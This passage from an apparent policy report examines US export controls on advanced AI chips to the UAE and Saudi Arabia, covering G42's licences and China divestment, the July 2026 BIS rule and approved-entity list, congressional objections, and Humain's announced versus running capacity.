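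In late June, Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the partnership a "positive development" because it replaced Huawei with Microsoft (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*, Fortune). He said Washington wanted trustworthy digital infrastructure in countries where the United States had a strong military or economic presence.

This is a good argument for removing Huawei's equipment from G42's data centres, since equipment from a hostile supplier could contain a backdoor. But removing it does much less to address the lawmakers' worry about Chinese users, because a Chinese company can rent an American chip in a building with no Chinese hardware.

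McCaul and John Moolenaar, who had succeeded Gallagher, were not satisfied. On 10 July 2024 they wrote to the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in a letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They asked the National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, to report on G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party or military. They also complained of moves to transfer sensitive technology "without congressional consultation or clearly defined regulations", as quoted by Verdict. The China committee's *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) said the deal could be very good for the United States, but called for it to be held back until Congress and the executive had examined it properly.

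Committee staff had also tried to question G42 and Emirati officials in person, but the UAE's ambassador intervened to stop the meetings, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News. The ambassador, who had taken part in the 2023 talks between BIS and G42, could have had many reasons for cancelling a visit by hostile questioners. Xiao had offered to open G42 to inspection by the CIA, but the episode showed that this openness did not extend to Congress.

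### The licences

In late 2024 Axios' *Scoop* reported that the US government had approved advanced chips for a data centre that Microsoft operates in the UAE. One source dated the approval to September. According to Axios' sources, the licence requires Microsoft to deny access to:

- people from countries under an American arms embargo, including China;
- people who are physically in China;
- the Chinese government, and anyone working for an organisation with its headquarters in China;
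- anyone on the Entity List or under US Treasury sanctions.

The licence also prohibits using the facility or its chips to train models for people from the arms-embargoed countries. Axios described the first set of rules as covering access to "the facility". The ban on people physically in China makes sense only if those rules cover remote access as well as entry to the building.

According to G42 documents seen by CSIS scholars, further licence requirements include inspections, record-keeping, computer security monitoring and telling BIS about any failure to comply. The reporting requirement depends on the company noticing and admitting its own failures. The value of the inspections depends on who carries them out, which CSIS does not specify. A later section covers the Regulated Technology Environment, G42's later control system for licensed chips.

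G42 may have had its own licence before this. On 13 September 2024, Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* reported that the United States had approved Nvidia chips for G42 earlier in the year, and that the company was starting to install them, including a sizeable order of H100s. This could be a different approval from the one Axios described, or a less precise account of the same one. If it was separate, its conditions are unknown.

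By the end of 2024, then, at least three commitments were in place, with different parties and different consequences.

| Commitment | Who made it | Who received it | What a breach could lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 understanding | G42 | BIS | Loss of access to American chips; possible blacklisting |
| Assurance agreement, April 2024 | Microsoft and G42 | Each other, with assurances to their home governments | Financial penalties on G42, through arbitration in London |
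| Export licence, late 2024 | Microsoft | BIS | Penalties under US export law; loss of the licence |

For Washington, the licence is the firmest of the three. It binds Microsoft, an American company with most of its business within reach of American courts, and BIS can enforce it without either company's consent. But it binds G42 mainly through Microsoft, and it covers only the chips Microsoft received.

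In November 2025, Microsoft said it expected to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and the end of 2029. It would have spent about $7.3 billion of this by the end of 2025, including the $1.5 billion stake in G42, more than $4.6 billion on data centres and other capital projects, and more than $1.2 billion in running costs. The remaining $7.9 billion was for the next four years.

Microsoft also disclosed how much computing power its licences covered. Those from the Biden administration had allowed it to accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, as Nvidia's much newer GB300s. Microsoft said the new licences came with "updated and stringent" safeguards, which it did not describe.

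These figures measure computing power in A100 equivalents, not physical chips. An H100 does about three times as much arithmetic as an A100, judging by Nvidia's specifications, and a GB300 does about two and a half times as much as an H100, according to Epoch AI. If Microsoft used a similar conversion, the 60,400 would be only about 7,500 physical chips. An inspector who expected to find 60,400 processors would be misled, as would anyone who compared that figure directly with the 35,000 Blackwell chips that G42 was authorised to buy that autumn.

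By the same conversion, all of Microsoft's licences to that point covered computing power equivalent to roughly 26,000 H100s, less than a third of what CSIS expected its three new data centres to hold. Either Microsoft still needed many more licences or it had scaled back its plans. The $5.5 billion it had set aside for further capital spending suggests it still needed more licences.

Microsoft also wrote that it was using the chips to provide models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, which would require copies of the models' weights in the UAE. The part of the second phase that most worried Congress therefore seems to have happened already, at least in Microsoft's own data centres. However, Microsoft operates these data centres, so G42 need not have received the weights.

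### Did G42 really cut its ties with China?

G42's main evidence for the break is the equipment it removed and the investments it gave up. The evidence that it removed the equipment is better.

A G42 representative told the CSIS scholars that the company had scrapped $1.7–2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, including Huawei's. Another admitted that a sizeable part of it had already lost much of its value. The Journal's investigation gives a figure of $150 million for Huawei equipment. Both figures could be right, because the first covers all Chinese hardware and the second only Huawei's, and one may be the purchase price and the other the value at the time of removal. G42 has published no inventory that would explain the gap.

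Several accounts agree that the removal took place. Microsoft told CSIS that its staff had watched it happen, and Semafor's sources said that G42 had stripped its older data centres even of Chinese parts that were unplugged. The CIA was also looking into G42 at the time and had no commercial stake in the answer. CSIS had one reason for doubt, which was that China made no public complaint, although it had retaliated against other countries for similar decisions. The scholars thought that this might point to a quiet understanding between China and the UAE. It might equally mean that China did not want to damage its relations with a major trading partner over one company's servers. (The UAE government paid the travel costs of some members of the CSIS delegation, though not for the research or writing.)

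G42's Chinese investments belonged to 42XFund, a $10 billion fund that G42 set up in 2022 with an offshoot of ADQ, a sovereign wealth fund chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon, according to the Financial Times' *Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US*. A senior G42 representative told CSIS that in November 2023 the company had "willingly" sold its stakes in ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and in xFusion and Honor, which Huawei used to own.

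In July 2024, five months after the fund said it had left China, Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024) reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had taken over the fund's management. Bloomberg's sources said the fund held stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Lunate belongs to International Holding Company, a conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. His private firm, Royal Group, owns most of International Holding Company and is also the parent of G42. The Chinese investments had therefore moved from one of his businesses to another.

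CSIS judged this closer to a reorganisation than a true divestment. It also noted that Lunate offers a fund holding shares in Alibaba and Xiaomi, but that is weaker evidence, because the fund tracks an index of Chinese companies and investors worldwide own similar funds.

Bloomberg could not establish what G42 promised, so it is unclear whether the transfer broke a promise. If the 2023 understanding required only that G42 itself hold no Chinese shares, the company complied. If the aim was to end the financial interest of the people who control G42, the transfer defeated it. BIS presumably knows which reading is right, but declined to comment on the understanding when Bloomberg asked.

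The man at the top of G42 still had money in ByteDance, the kind of customer that the rules on Chinese users are meant to exclude and that G42's checks should turn away. His stake doesn't by itself give ByteDance access to chips, but it gives him a reason to want the company to do well, which matters in judging how far to trust those checks.

American officials and politicians still disagree about how complete the break was. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing that to the best of his knowledge G42 had severed its Chinese ties, and that the government had looked into it thoroughly. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by Senate Banking Democrats the same year, accused G42 of trying to obscure those ties by moving the investments. The report bases this accusation on Bloomberg's 2024 article and adds no new evidence about the transfer.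 It also cites reported intelligence, discussed in a later section, that technology from G42 had helped China improve its missiles.

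## What do the United States and the UAE now require of each other?

In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments added an agreement to the promises Microsoft and G42 had already made to each other. The UAE agreed to invest in the United States and prevent the diversion of American technology, and the United States agreed to help the UAE build data centres that would need huge numbers of American chips. Since July 2026 G42 has been able to buy those chips without a licence, but that permission expires in April 2027 unless BIS extends it.

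### The May 2025 framework

The two governments called their agreement the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership and have said little about it in public. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the United States would support the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, which would meet "robust US security standards". The two governments would also make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States and set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress.

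According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". It also agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion. In its announcement of the campus, the U.S. Department of Commerce said that the two countries would improve know-your-customer checks, and that the computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that American companies would operate the data centres.

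None of these statements gives a number of chips. The well-known figures come from anonymous sources, who described a draft to Reuters while the two sides were still negotiating. Freifeld reported in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* that the draft allowed the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025 until at least 2027, and possibly until 2030. G42 would get a fifth of them, or 100,000 a year, and American companies building in the UAE would share the rest. An earlier plan would have approved only about 100,000 chips a year in total, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025).

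Reuters' sources said G42's one-fifth share alone would provide three or four times the computing power that the UAE could have had under the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule. But the rule would have let companies exceed its national caps if they accepted security commitments.

The 2025 draft raised the limit on chips before the two countries had settled the security commitments. One of Reuters' sources said a later working group would decide on these and define what counted as an advanced chip. Bloomberg reported that some Trump administration officials thought the accord lacked sufficiently detailed security conditions and that the United States had not got enough in return for the higher limit, especially on China.

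The investment promise is also vague, because there are at least three versions of it. In the White House's version, data centres in the United States would match all those in the UAE in size and power. In the draft that Reuters described, G42 had to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built at home. Bloomberg reported that the UAE would match the value of chip shipments dollar for dollar. At Epoch AI's estimate of $3.8 billion for 100 megawatts, matching the full 5-gigawatt campus would cost about $190 billion, and matching only G42's fifth would cost about $38 billion. Either sum would count towards the UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, which the UAE has not broken down into projects.

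### The first licences

The Commerce Department used the timing of licences to make the UAE keep its investment promise. By October 2025 it had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies operating in the UAE, including Oracle, but none for G42. A US official told Bloomberg that the approvals came after the UAE had made concrete plans for an equal investment in the United States. The timing of further licences would depend partly on how those plans developed. Microsoft's September licences may have been part of this batch, since Bloomberg and Microsoft each described the approvals they reported as the first under Trump.

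Licensing only American companies fitted the policy Lutnick had described to lawmakers a few weeks after the president's Gulf trip. He said allies could buy AI chips as long as an approved American operator ran the data centre and the cloud service connected to it. BIS would then always have a company it could easily hold to account under American law.

On 19 November 2025 the US Department of Commerce went further and approved sales to G42 and to Saudi Arabia's Humain. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips. That was about a third of G42's reported annual share. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would monitor their compliance. It did not mention an American operator.

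BIS was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" when the department made the announcement, so the details may not have been final. BIS has not published them. Mohammed Soliman argued in a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, that it should, so that investors and other governments would know what standard they had to meet. Publication would also have let outsiders compare the requirements with the rules that came later. G42 said, according to Inc. Arabia, that the chips would come under its Regulated Technology Environment, the control system that it had built and BIS had approved.

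### Talks during the war

The working group met in Washington on 26 March 2026, a few weeks into the war with Iran. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that the 2025 agreement had called for the group and that current events made its work "even more meaningful" (The National, 2026).

After the joint meeting, the State Department reaffirmed "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The two governments also agreed to more technical exchanges on how to apply export controls and screen investments. "Demonstrable" suggests that Washington wanted evidence as well as promises. Some of that evidence was to come from a shared monitoring system called the "common operating picture" (described in a later section). Helberg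 had told Congress in February that the system was a voluntary pilot, according to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI* (Combs, 2026).

The UAE has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains that AI depends on. In the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*, an Emirati official said the country was proud to be among the first in the Gulf to join, and promised support through investments and shared projects. Membership brings the UAE closer to Washington's other technology partners. But the UAE belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments agree which sensitive goods to restrict, and Pax Silica is a poor substitute for joining them.

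### What the July 2026 rule changed

Emirati officials had lobbied for years for easier access to chips. After the war began, Sheikh Tahnoon and others took their case directly to the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Jerusalem Post. They pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a major defence partner of the United States in 2016. The UAE received the same designation in 2024, and only these two countries hold it, as the UAE's ambassador notes in *UAE Welcomes US Decision to Advance Export Control Designation* (Al Otaiba, 2026).

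The Bureau of Industry and Security changed the UAE's export-control status on 10 July 2026. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives three main reasons: the defence partnership, the UAE's support in the war, and its commitment to preventing diversion.

The first part of the rule removes the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4. Exporters can now use more licence exceptions for goods with missile, chemical or biological uses, and Americans face fewer limits on helping with Emirati missile and drone programmes. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) points out that the underlying licence requirements remain, so some newspapers were wrong to describe such goods as licence-free.

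The second part adds the UAE to group A:5. Exporters to countries in that group can normally use an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers some military goods, satellites and sensitive industrial equipment. For the UAE, BIS allows the exception only if the final recipient and every end user are on a new list of approved entities.

On their own, these two changes would have freed AI chips from licensing altogether. BIS had been enforcing the chip licence requirement only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6, and for Chinese-owned companies anywhere. The UAE no longer met the test for countries. BIS therefore made an exception to this policy, according to the Federal Register notice. It still requires a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE, or to transfer them within it, unless the final recipient and every end user are on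 the approved-entity list with permission to receive chips.

The rule also helps Emirati investors. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) explains that fewer of their deals will now need a mandatory filing with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign investments for security risks. This partly fulfils Washington's 2025 promise to make investment easier.

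### Who is on the approved-entity list

The list has three classes of approved recipients. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence for advanced chips.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Other goods under STA | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes | None given |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed | No | 6 April 2027 |
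| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | None given |
| MGX | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
| State-owned corporations and other companies not on the list | Licence needed | No | Not applicable |

The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees. This is meant to stop a ministry from ordering chips on its own authority for a state-owned company to run, but to enforce it BIS would have to know who was running them. The UAE's defence ministry can receive chips indefinitely, and BIS attached no security terms to the ministry's entry.

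G42 and Core42 are approved only for chips. Their entries name one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology, and only the American companies have approval that covers their subsidiaries in general. Khazna, which builds G42's data centres, is not on the list, so a seller would seem to need a licence from BIS to supply it with chips. Khazna can presumably still house chips that belong to G42 or Microsoft.

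BIS also left the address column blank for both companies, so inspectors cannot use the new list to find out which buildings to visit. According to a note, addresses only help exporters identify a buyer, which may receive goods at any of its premises in the UAE. (The note refers to goods under STA, for which neither company is approved.) The validated end-user programme was stricter because it approved particular goods for a particular address.

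Other companies, including state-owned ones, can ask to join. The commerce secretary must consult the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser and decide within 30 days, and BIS must tell the applicant the decision within another five days. BIS will consider the applicant's track record and ability to comply, but the rule does not specify what information an applicant should submit, according to Latham & Watkins. The departments of Defense and Energy sit on the committee that decides on validated end users, but have no formal role in this process.

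BIS has promised to look favourably on MGX's applications for chips and servers, but each shipment still needs a licence, to which BIS can attach conditions. For now, BIS has more formal control over chips that go to MGX, an investment company, than over those that go to G42, an AI group, although Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both.

Unlike the 2025 bargain, the rule does not cap the number of chips that approved companies can buy or reserve four-fifths of them for American firms. It also does not require an American company to operate the data centres. American firms may still buy most of the chips, because they have the customers, and a shortage of finished buildings will limit all buyers for a while. But the rule would not stop G42 from buying a much larger share than the draft had given it.

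### The April 2027 deadline

The permission for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS issues a notice before then. In the rule's preamble, BIS links this date to a plan for G42 to become American-owned. If the two companies are not "U.S. companies" by the deadline, they must apply through the 30-day process to keep their status.

BIS does not define "US company". The term could mean a company headquartered in the United States, incorporated there, or owned mostly by Americans. The expiry clause does not mention nationality. Read literally, it would end G42's permission even if G42 had become a US company the month before, unless BIS acted. BIS could also extend the permission if G42 were still Emirati.

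Automatic expiry gives Washington some leverage because BIS can let the permission run out without proving that G42 broke a promise. G42 has a reason to comply, at least until BIS decides whether to renew the permission.

The deadline has much less effect on chips that have already arrived, because the rule does not require G42 to return them or stop using them. At the rate in the 2025 draft, G42 would receive about 74,000 chips during the 270-day permission, and it is free to buy more. Any doubt about renewal gives the company a reason to take delivery early.

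### Did the safeguards fall away?

The July article in Just Security makes the main case against the rule. The United States had limited Chinese companies' remote access to Emirati data centres through conditions in export licences. The article argues that those limits, and the other security conditions on G42's earlier shipments, no longer apply now that approved buyers need no licence. The US government also has less information about what happens in the data centres and less legal power over it.

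For new shipments, the text of the rule largely supports this argument. BIS put no security conditions in G42's entry. An exporter that uses STA has to meet that exception's terms, but G42's chips come in under a separate provision that has no such terms. The same is true of Microsoft, which can now bring in more chips without accepting a licence like the one it received in 2024. BIS expects the rule to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, but each would have been a chance to set conditions.

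It is less clear whether the conditions on chips that arrived before July still apply. *Just Security* treats the old licences as no longer applying, but the rule does not address this.

The requirement that BIS approve "all end users" probably doesn't exclude a Chinese company that rents computing power from G42. Under BIS's long-standing view that renting out computing power was not an export, the end user is the company that runs the chip, not its cloud customers.

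Some of the criticism goes too far. *Just Security* wrote that G42 could now buy millions of chips and build huge data centres "at home and abroad", but the list covers only deliveries in the UAE, and G42's place on it is temporary. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that G42 had gained licence-free access to AI chips and "other sensitive U.S. technology", but the rule grants that access only for the chips and related computing equipment.

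BIS stated that a place on the list does not override Part 744 of the export rules, which restricts exports according to who will use an item and for what purpose, and includes the Entity List. A seller that knows chips bought by G42 are going to a blacklisted Chinese organisation still needs a licence. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) advises clients that exporters must still check the parties to a sale, the intended use and any sanctions, and keep records. Chinese-owned companies in the UAE also still need a licence to buy advanced chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, had welcomed the government's decision to enforce that restriction (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

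Unlike a licence condition, much of Part 744 depends on what the seller knows, and Nvidia may not know who is logging in to a server a year after delivering it. A licence can require the buyer to keep records of its users, admit inspectors and report its own failures.

BIS closed part of the gap with its November 2026 rule on data centres that supply a significant volume of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The new licence requirement appears to be the kind of end-use restriction that the approved list does not override. If so, it also applies to G42. The rule does not restore the inspections and reports that a licence could require, nor does it cover smaller rentals, which Microsoft's 2024 licence seems to have prohibited for many Chinese users.

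Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said that the July rule would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary "inaccurate", according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026). BIS pointed to the UAE's own trade controls, its work with Emirati authorities, and the presence of an American export control officer in the country. All of these were in place before July, so they suggest that some protection continues but do not show that it has improved.

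A better argument for improvement is that G42 now has more to lose. It will want BIS to renew its permission in April, and BIS will look at its record. That gives G42 a good reason to keep its Regulated Technology Environment running and to turn away questionable customers. But the rule does not require G42 to use that system, so it could relax its controls without breaking the rule, and BIS might not find out before deciding whether to renew.

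*Just Security* also found no sign that the UAE had made any new security commitments in exchange for its new status. Consistent with this, BIS referred in its announcement to the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion only in general terms. The specific commitment it said the UAE had reaffirmed was to make matching investments in American data centres. There may also be private undertakings, but in public Washington has been much more precise about the money it expects than about the evidence of compliance.

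### The response in Congress

Freifeld reported on the day of the announcement that the UAE is the only member of group A:5 that does not belong to any of the multilateral export control regimes. Former officials and others quoted in Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* said that career staff at the Commerce Department had warned against giving the country such broad access and that the administration ignored them.

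In a letter to Lutnick that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published on 5 August, Warren asked whether the departments of State, Defense and Energy had raised concerns. She also asked whether anyone had analysed the risk that China's military or intelligence agencies would use G42's chips.

She and other Democrats also allege a conflict of interest. In January 2025, days before Trump's inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon bought a 49 per cent stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the president's sons had helped found. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year later. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, House Democrats asked for a review of whether outside financial interests had influenced the licences for G42.

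The timing does not prove that the investment affected the decision, and the UAE's support in the war is another possible explanation. Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with the company or the president's family. The stake still matters for verification, because the president's family does business with G42's chairman while the administration decides whether G42 has behaved well enough to keep its chips.

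On 19 August two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, sent Lutnick further questions, which the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026) published. They wrongly described countries in groups D:3 and D:4 as subject to American arms embargoes, which apply only to group D:5. They asked what the UAE had changed in its conduct to earn the upgrade and requested, by 2 September, the text of any agreements between the two governments on diversion. Fifteen months after the framework, senior members of the House were still asking to see what the UAE had promised, and without the text they could not judge what would count as a breach.

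Congress could also write safeguards into law. The Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026) lists several bills she introduced with Republicans. The GAIN AI Act would make chip companies offer their products to American buyers before exporting them to countries of concern, which her office says include the UAE. The Senate passed an earlier version in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act would direct the commerce secretary to require security mechanisms for advanced chips. If Congress applied that requirement to every exported chip, BIS could not waive it by adding the buyer to a list.

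## How does Saudi Arabia's case differ?

Saudi Arabia has put its main AI projects into one company, Humain. Exporters still need an American licence to send Humain advanced chips, while G42 has been able to buy them without one since July 2026. Humain has made fewer public promises than G42, and it has announced plans for far more computing power than it has running.

### Who owns and runs Humain

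The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain in May 2025. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs the company. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously ran Aramco Digital, a subsidiary of the state oil company, according to *Tareq Amin*, a LEAP conference profile.

In November 2026 Aramco completed its purchase of 49 per cent of Humain, and PIF kept the other 51 per cent. According to *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026), Aramco is to contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets. The Saudi state controls both shareholders, so Humain has no American investor with a seat on the board, as G42 has in Microsoft.

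In September 2026 Humain was aiming for 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). By November it had raised the 2030 target to 3 gigawatts. All the data centres in Saudi Arabia, including those that do no AI work, had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026.

### What Humain has announced and what is running

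Nvidia announced in May 2025 that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, starting with 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. That November the two companies raised the plan to as many as 600,000 chips over three years, some for data centres in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud*.

Humain announced two other large deals at the same time, in a press release called *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA*. Humain and xAI would develop data centres in Saudi Arabia, including one of more than 500 megawatts. AWS would install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh.

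Humain has also made deals with Nvidia's competitors. Fortune (2025) reported a $10 billion deal with AMD for 500 megawatts over five years and a partnership with Qualcomm for 200 megawatts. AMD, Cisco and Humain now have a joint venture that aims for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

Adding these figures together would count some chips twice. For example, the first cluster that Humain is launching with xAI uses the 18,000 chips that Nvidia had already announced in May.

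The US government has publicly approved much less. In November 2025 it authorised Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, the same limit it set for G42. This is about 6 per cent of 600,000, but the comparison is rough because the 600,000 includes chips meant for American data centres, which need no export licence.

Deliveries are harder to confirm. At least some Blackwell chips reached Humain in December 2025, according to Just Security. Ismail (2026) reported in *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* that on 1 September 2026 Humain's Nvidia cloud had 1.1 megawatts in operation and was more than 90 per cent full.

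In October 2026 Humain estimated that 84 megawatts would power about 27,000 chips under its latest plan with Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). At that ratio, 3.1 kilowatts a chip, 1.1 megawatts would run about 350 chips. At 2 kilowatts a chip, the ratio for most of the Emirati sites, it would run 550.

| Stage | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
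| Nvidia plan, November 2025 (Saudi Arabia and the United States) | up to 600,000 | not given |
| US authorisation for Humain, November 2025 | equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | about 100 MW |
| Expansion announced in October 2026 | about 27,000 | up to 84 MW |
| Nvidia cloud running on 1 September 2026 | roughly 350–550 | 1.1 MW |

Nine months after the approval, Humain's Nvidia cloud was using between 1 and 2 per cent of the authorised number of chips. The rest may never have left the factory, or some may have been in Saudi Arabia waiting for a finished building. This matters to inspectors because a server in a crate is easier to move unnoticed than one in a working cluster. In its January 2026 memo, the Middle East Institute called for a defined period between approval and delivery, mainly to help companies plan. A published delivery schedule would also give inspectors something to check shipments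 against.

The 1.1 megawatts leaves out Humain's AMD systems, which were serving customers by early September. The Commerce Department defined the authorisation as an "equivalent" number of Nvidia chips, so Humain may have used part of it to buy from AMD. AMD may also have had a separate licence. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much of the authorisation is left.

Humain expects to increase its Nvidia cloud to 35.1 megawatts by 2027. The 84-megawatt October expansion is due to begin in the last quarter of 2026 and continue into 2027, with 50 megawatts for an American customer that Humain has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

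Humain's borrowing also suggests a modest start. On 8 November 2026 it signed two loans with a state infrastructure fund. One will pay for chips to fill about 25 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and the other for grid connections that could serve up to 1 gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

Humain also plans a larger, 360-megawatt site at Neom, the kingdom's new development on the Red Sea, and expects to open it in phases from late 2027. The Dutch cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement to use up to 50 megawatts there, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Nebius rents computing power to its own customers, so Humain could know its tenant without knowing who was using the chips.

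### What Saudi Arabia and Humain have promised

Humain made its clearest promise about China in an interview in October 2025, three weeks before the chip approval. Amin said the company had given American officials detailed guarantees, including that it would not buy equipment from Huawei. "In our case, I will never do that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

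The promise covers only purchases from one supplier, so it does not stop Humain from buying from other Chinese manufacturers or renting its chips to Chinese companies. Humain's other guarantees may address both points, but it has not published them.

The American and Saudi governments have disclosed even less. They signed a memorandum of understanding on AI on 18 November 2025, during the crown prince's visit to Washington. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes it in one sentence, which says the kingdom gets access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (2025) reports that the White House had no further details to give when a reporter asked for more.

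The next day Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, which appears to be a second document. It covers the supply of advanced chips, AI applications, data centres, training and investment, according to the joint statement reported in Argaam's *Saudi Arabia, US sign strategic AI partnership* (2025). The article mentions "shared security commitments" but not China, diversion or inspections.

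A memorandum of understanding normally records what two governments intend and creates no legal duties. The United States and Saudi Arabia haven't published theirs, so outsiders can't tell whether it is an exception. The US–UAE framework is also unpublished, but those two governments did announce some of its security terms.

Saudi Arabia's firmest commitments are probably the unpublished conditions that the US Department of Commerce attached to Humain's chip approval, because the department can enforce them by refusing further licences.

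### Saudi ties to Chinese technology companies

Saudi Arabia's links with Chinese technology companies are older than Humain. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and Alibaba Cloud has a joint venture with the Saudi telecoms company stc. In 2024 a venture fund belonging to Aramco was reportedly one of several investors in a $400 million round for Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer. BIS added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025.

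Fortune reported that Aramco has also spoken openly about using models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. This shows that Aramco still had ties to Chinese AI companies a year before it bought almost half of Humain. It is not diversion, though, because running a Chinese model on an American chip doesn't give the Chinese developer any computing power.

In September 2026 Humain announced humain-m3, an Arabic language model it had commissioned from MiniMax, a Chinese developer based in Shanghai, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026).

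The important question for Washington is where MiniMax trained the model. If MiniMax used its own computers in China, Humain was only a customer. If it used Humain's chips, a Chinese company had remote access to controlled hardware, even though Humain would own the model. The licence conditions may have prohibited such access. The November 2026 rule on remote access could also apply to a similar future project that used enough computing power.

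Neither Humain nor Aramco appears to have announced a break with China like G42's. Humain had less to break with because it was a new company with no old Huawei data centres to strip out. Its freedom from Huawei equipment became less certain when Aramco agreed to contribute its computing assets, which the companies have not listed. A promise not to buy from Huawei does not clearly cover equipment contributed by a shareholder.

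### The two countries compared

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Status under US rules | Group A:5 since July 2026; listed recipients need no licence for AI chips | No A:5 status as of September 2026; exporters need a licence |
| Main state-linked companies | G42, Core42, Khazna, MGX, Mubadala | Humain, owned by PIF and Aramco |
| American operator | Microsoft runs its own data centres; OpenAI and Oracle are to run the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE | Humain runs its own cloud; AWS is to manage the AI Zone in Riyadh |
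| American shareholder | Microsoft and Silver Lake own stakes in G42 | None |
| Published controls | G42 has named its control system, the RTE; licence conditions are secret | Humain has named no equivalent; licence conditions are secret |
| Chinese equipment | G42 removed it, and Microsoft and others gave accounts of the removal | Humain's chief executive promised not to buy from Huawei |
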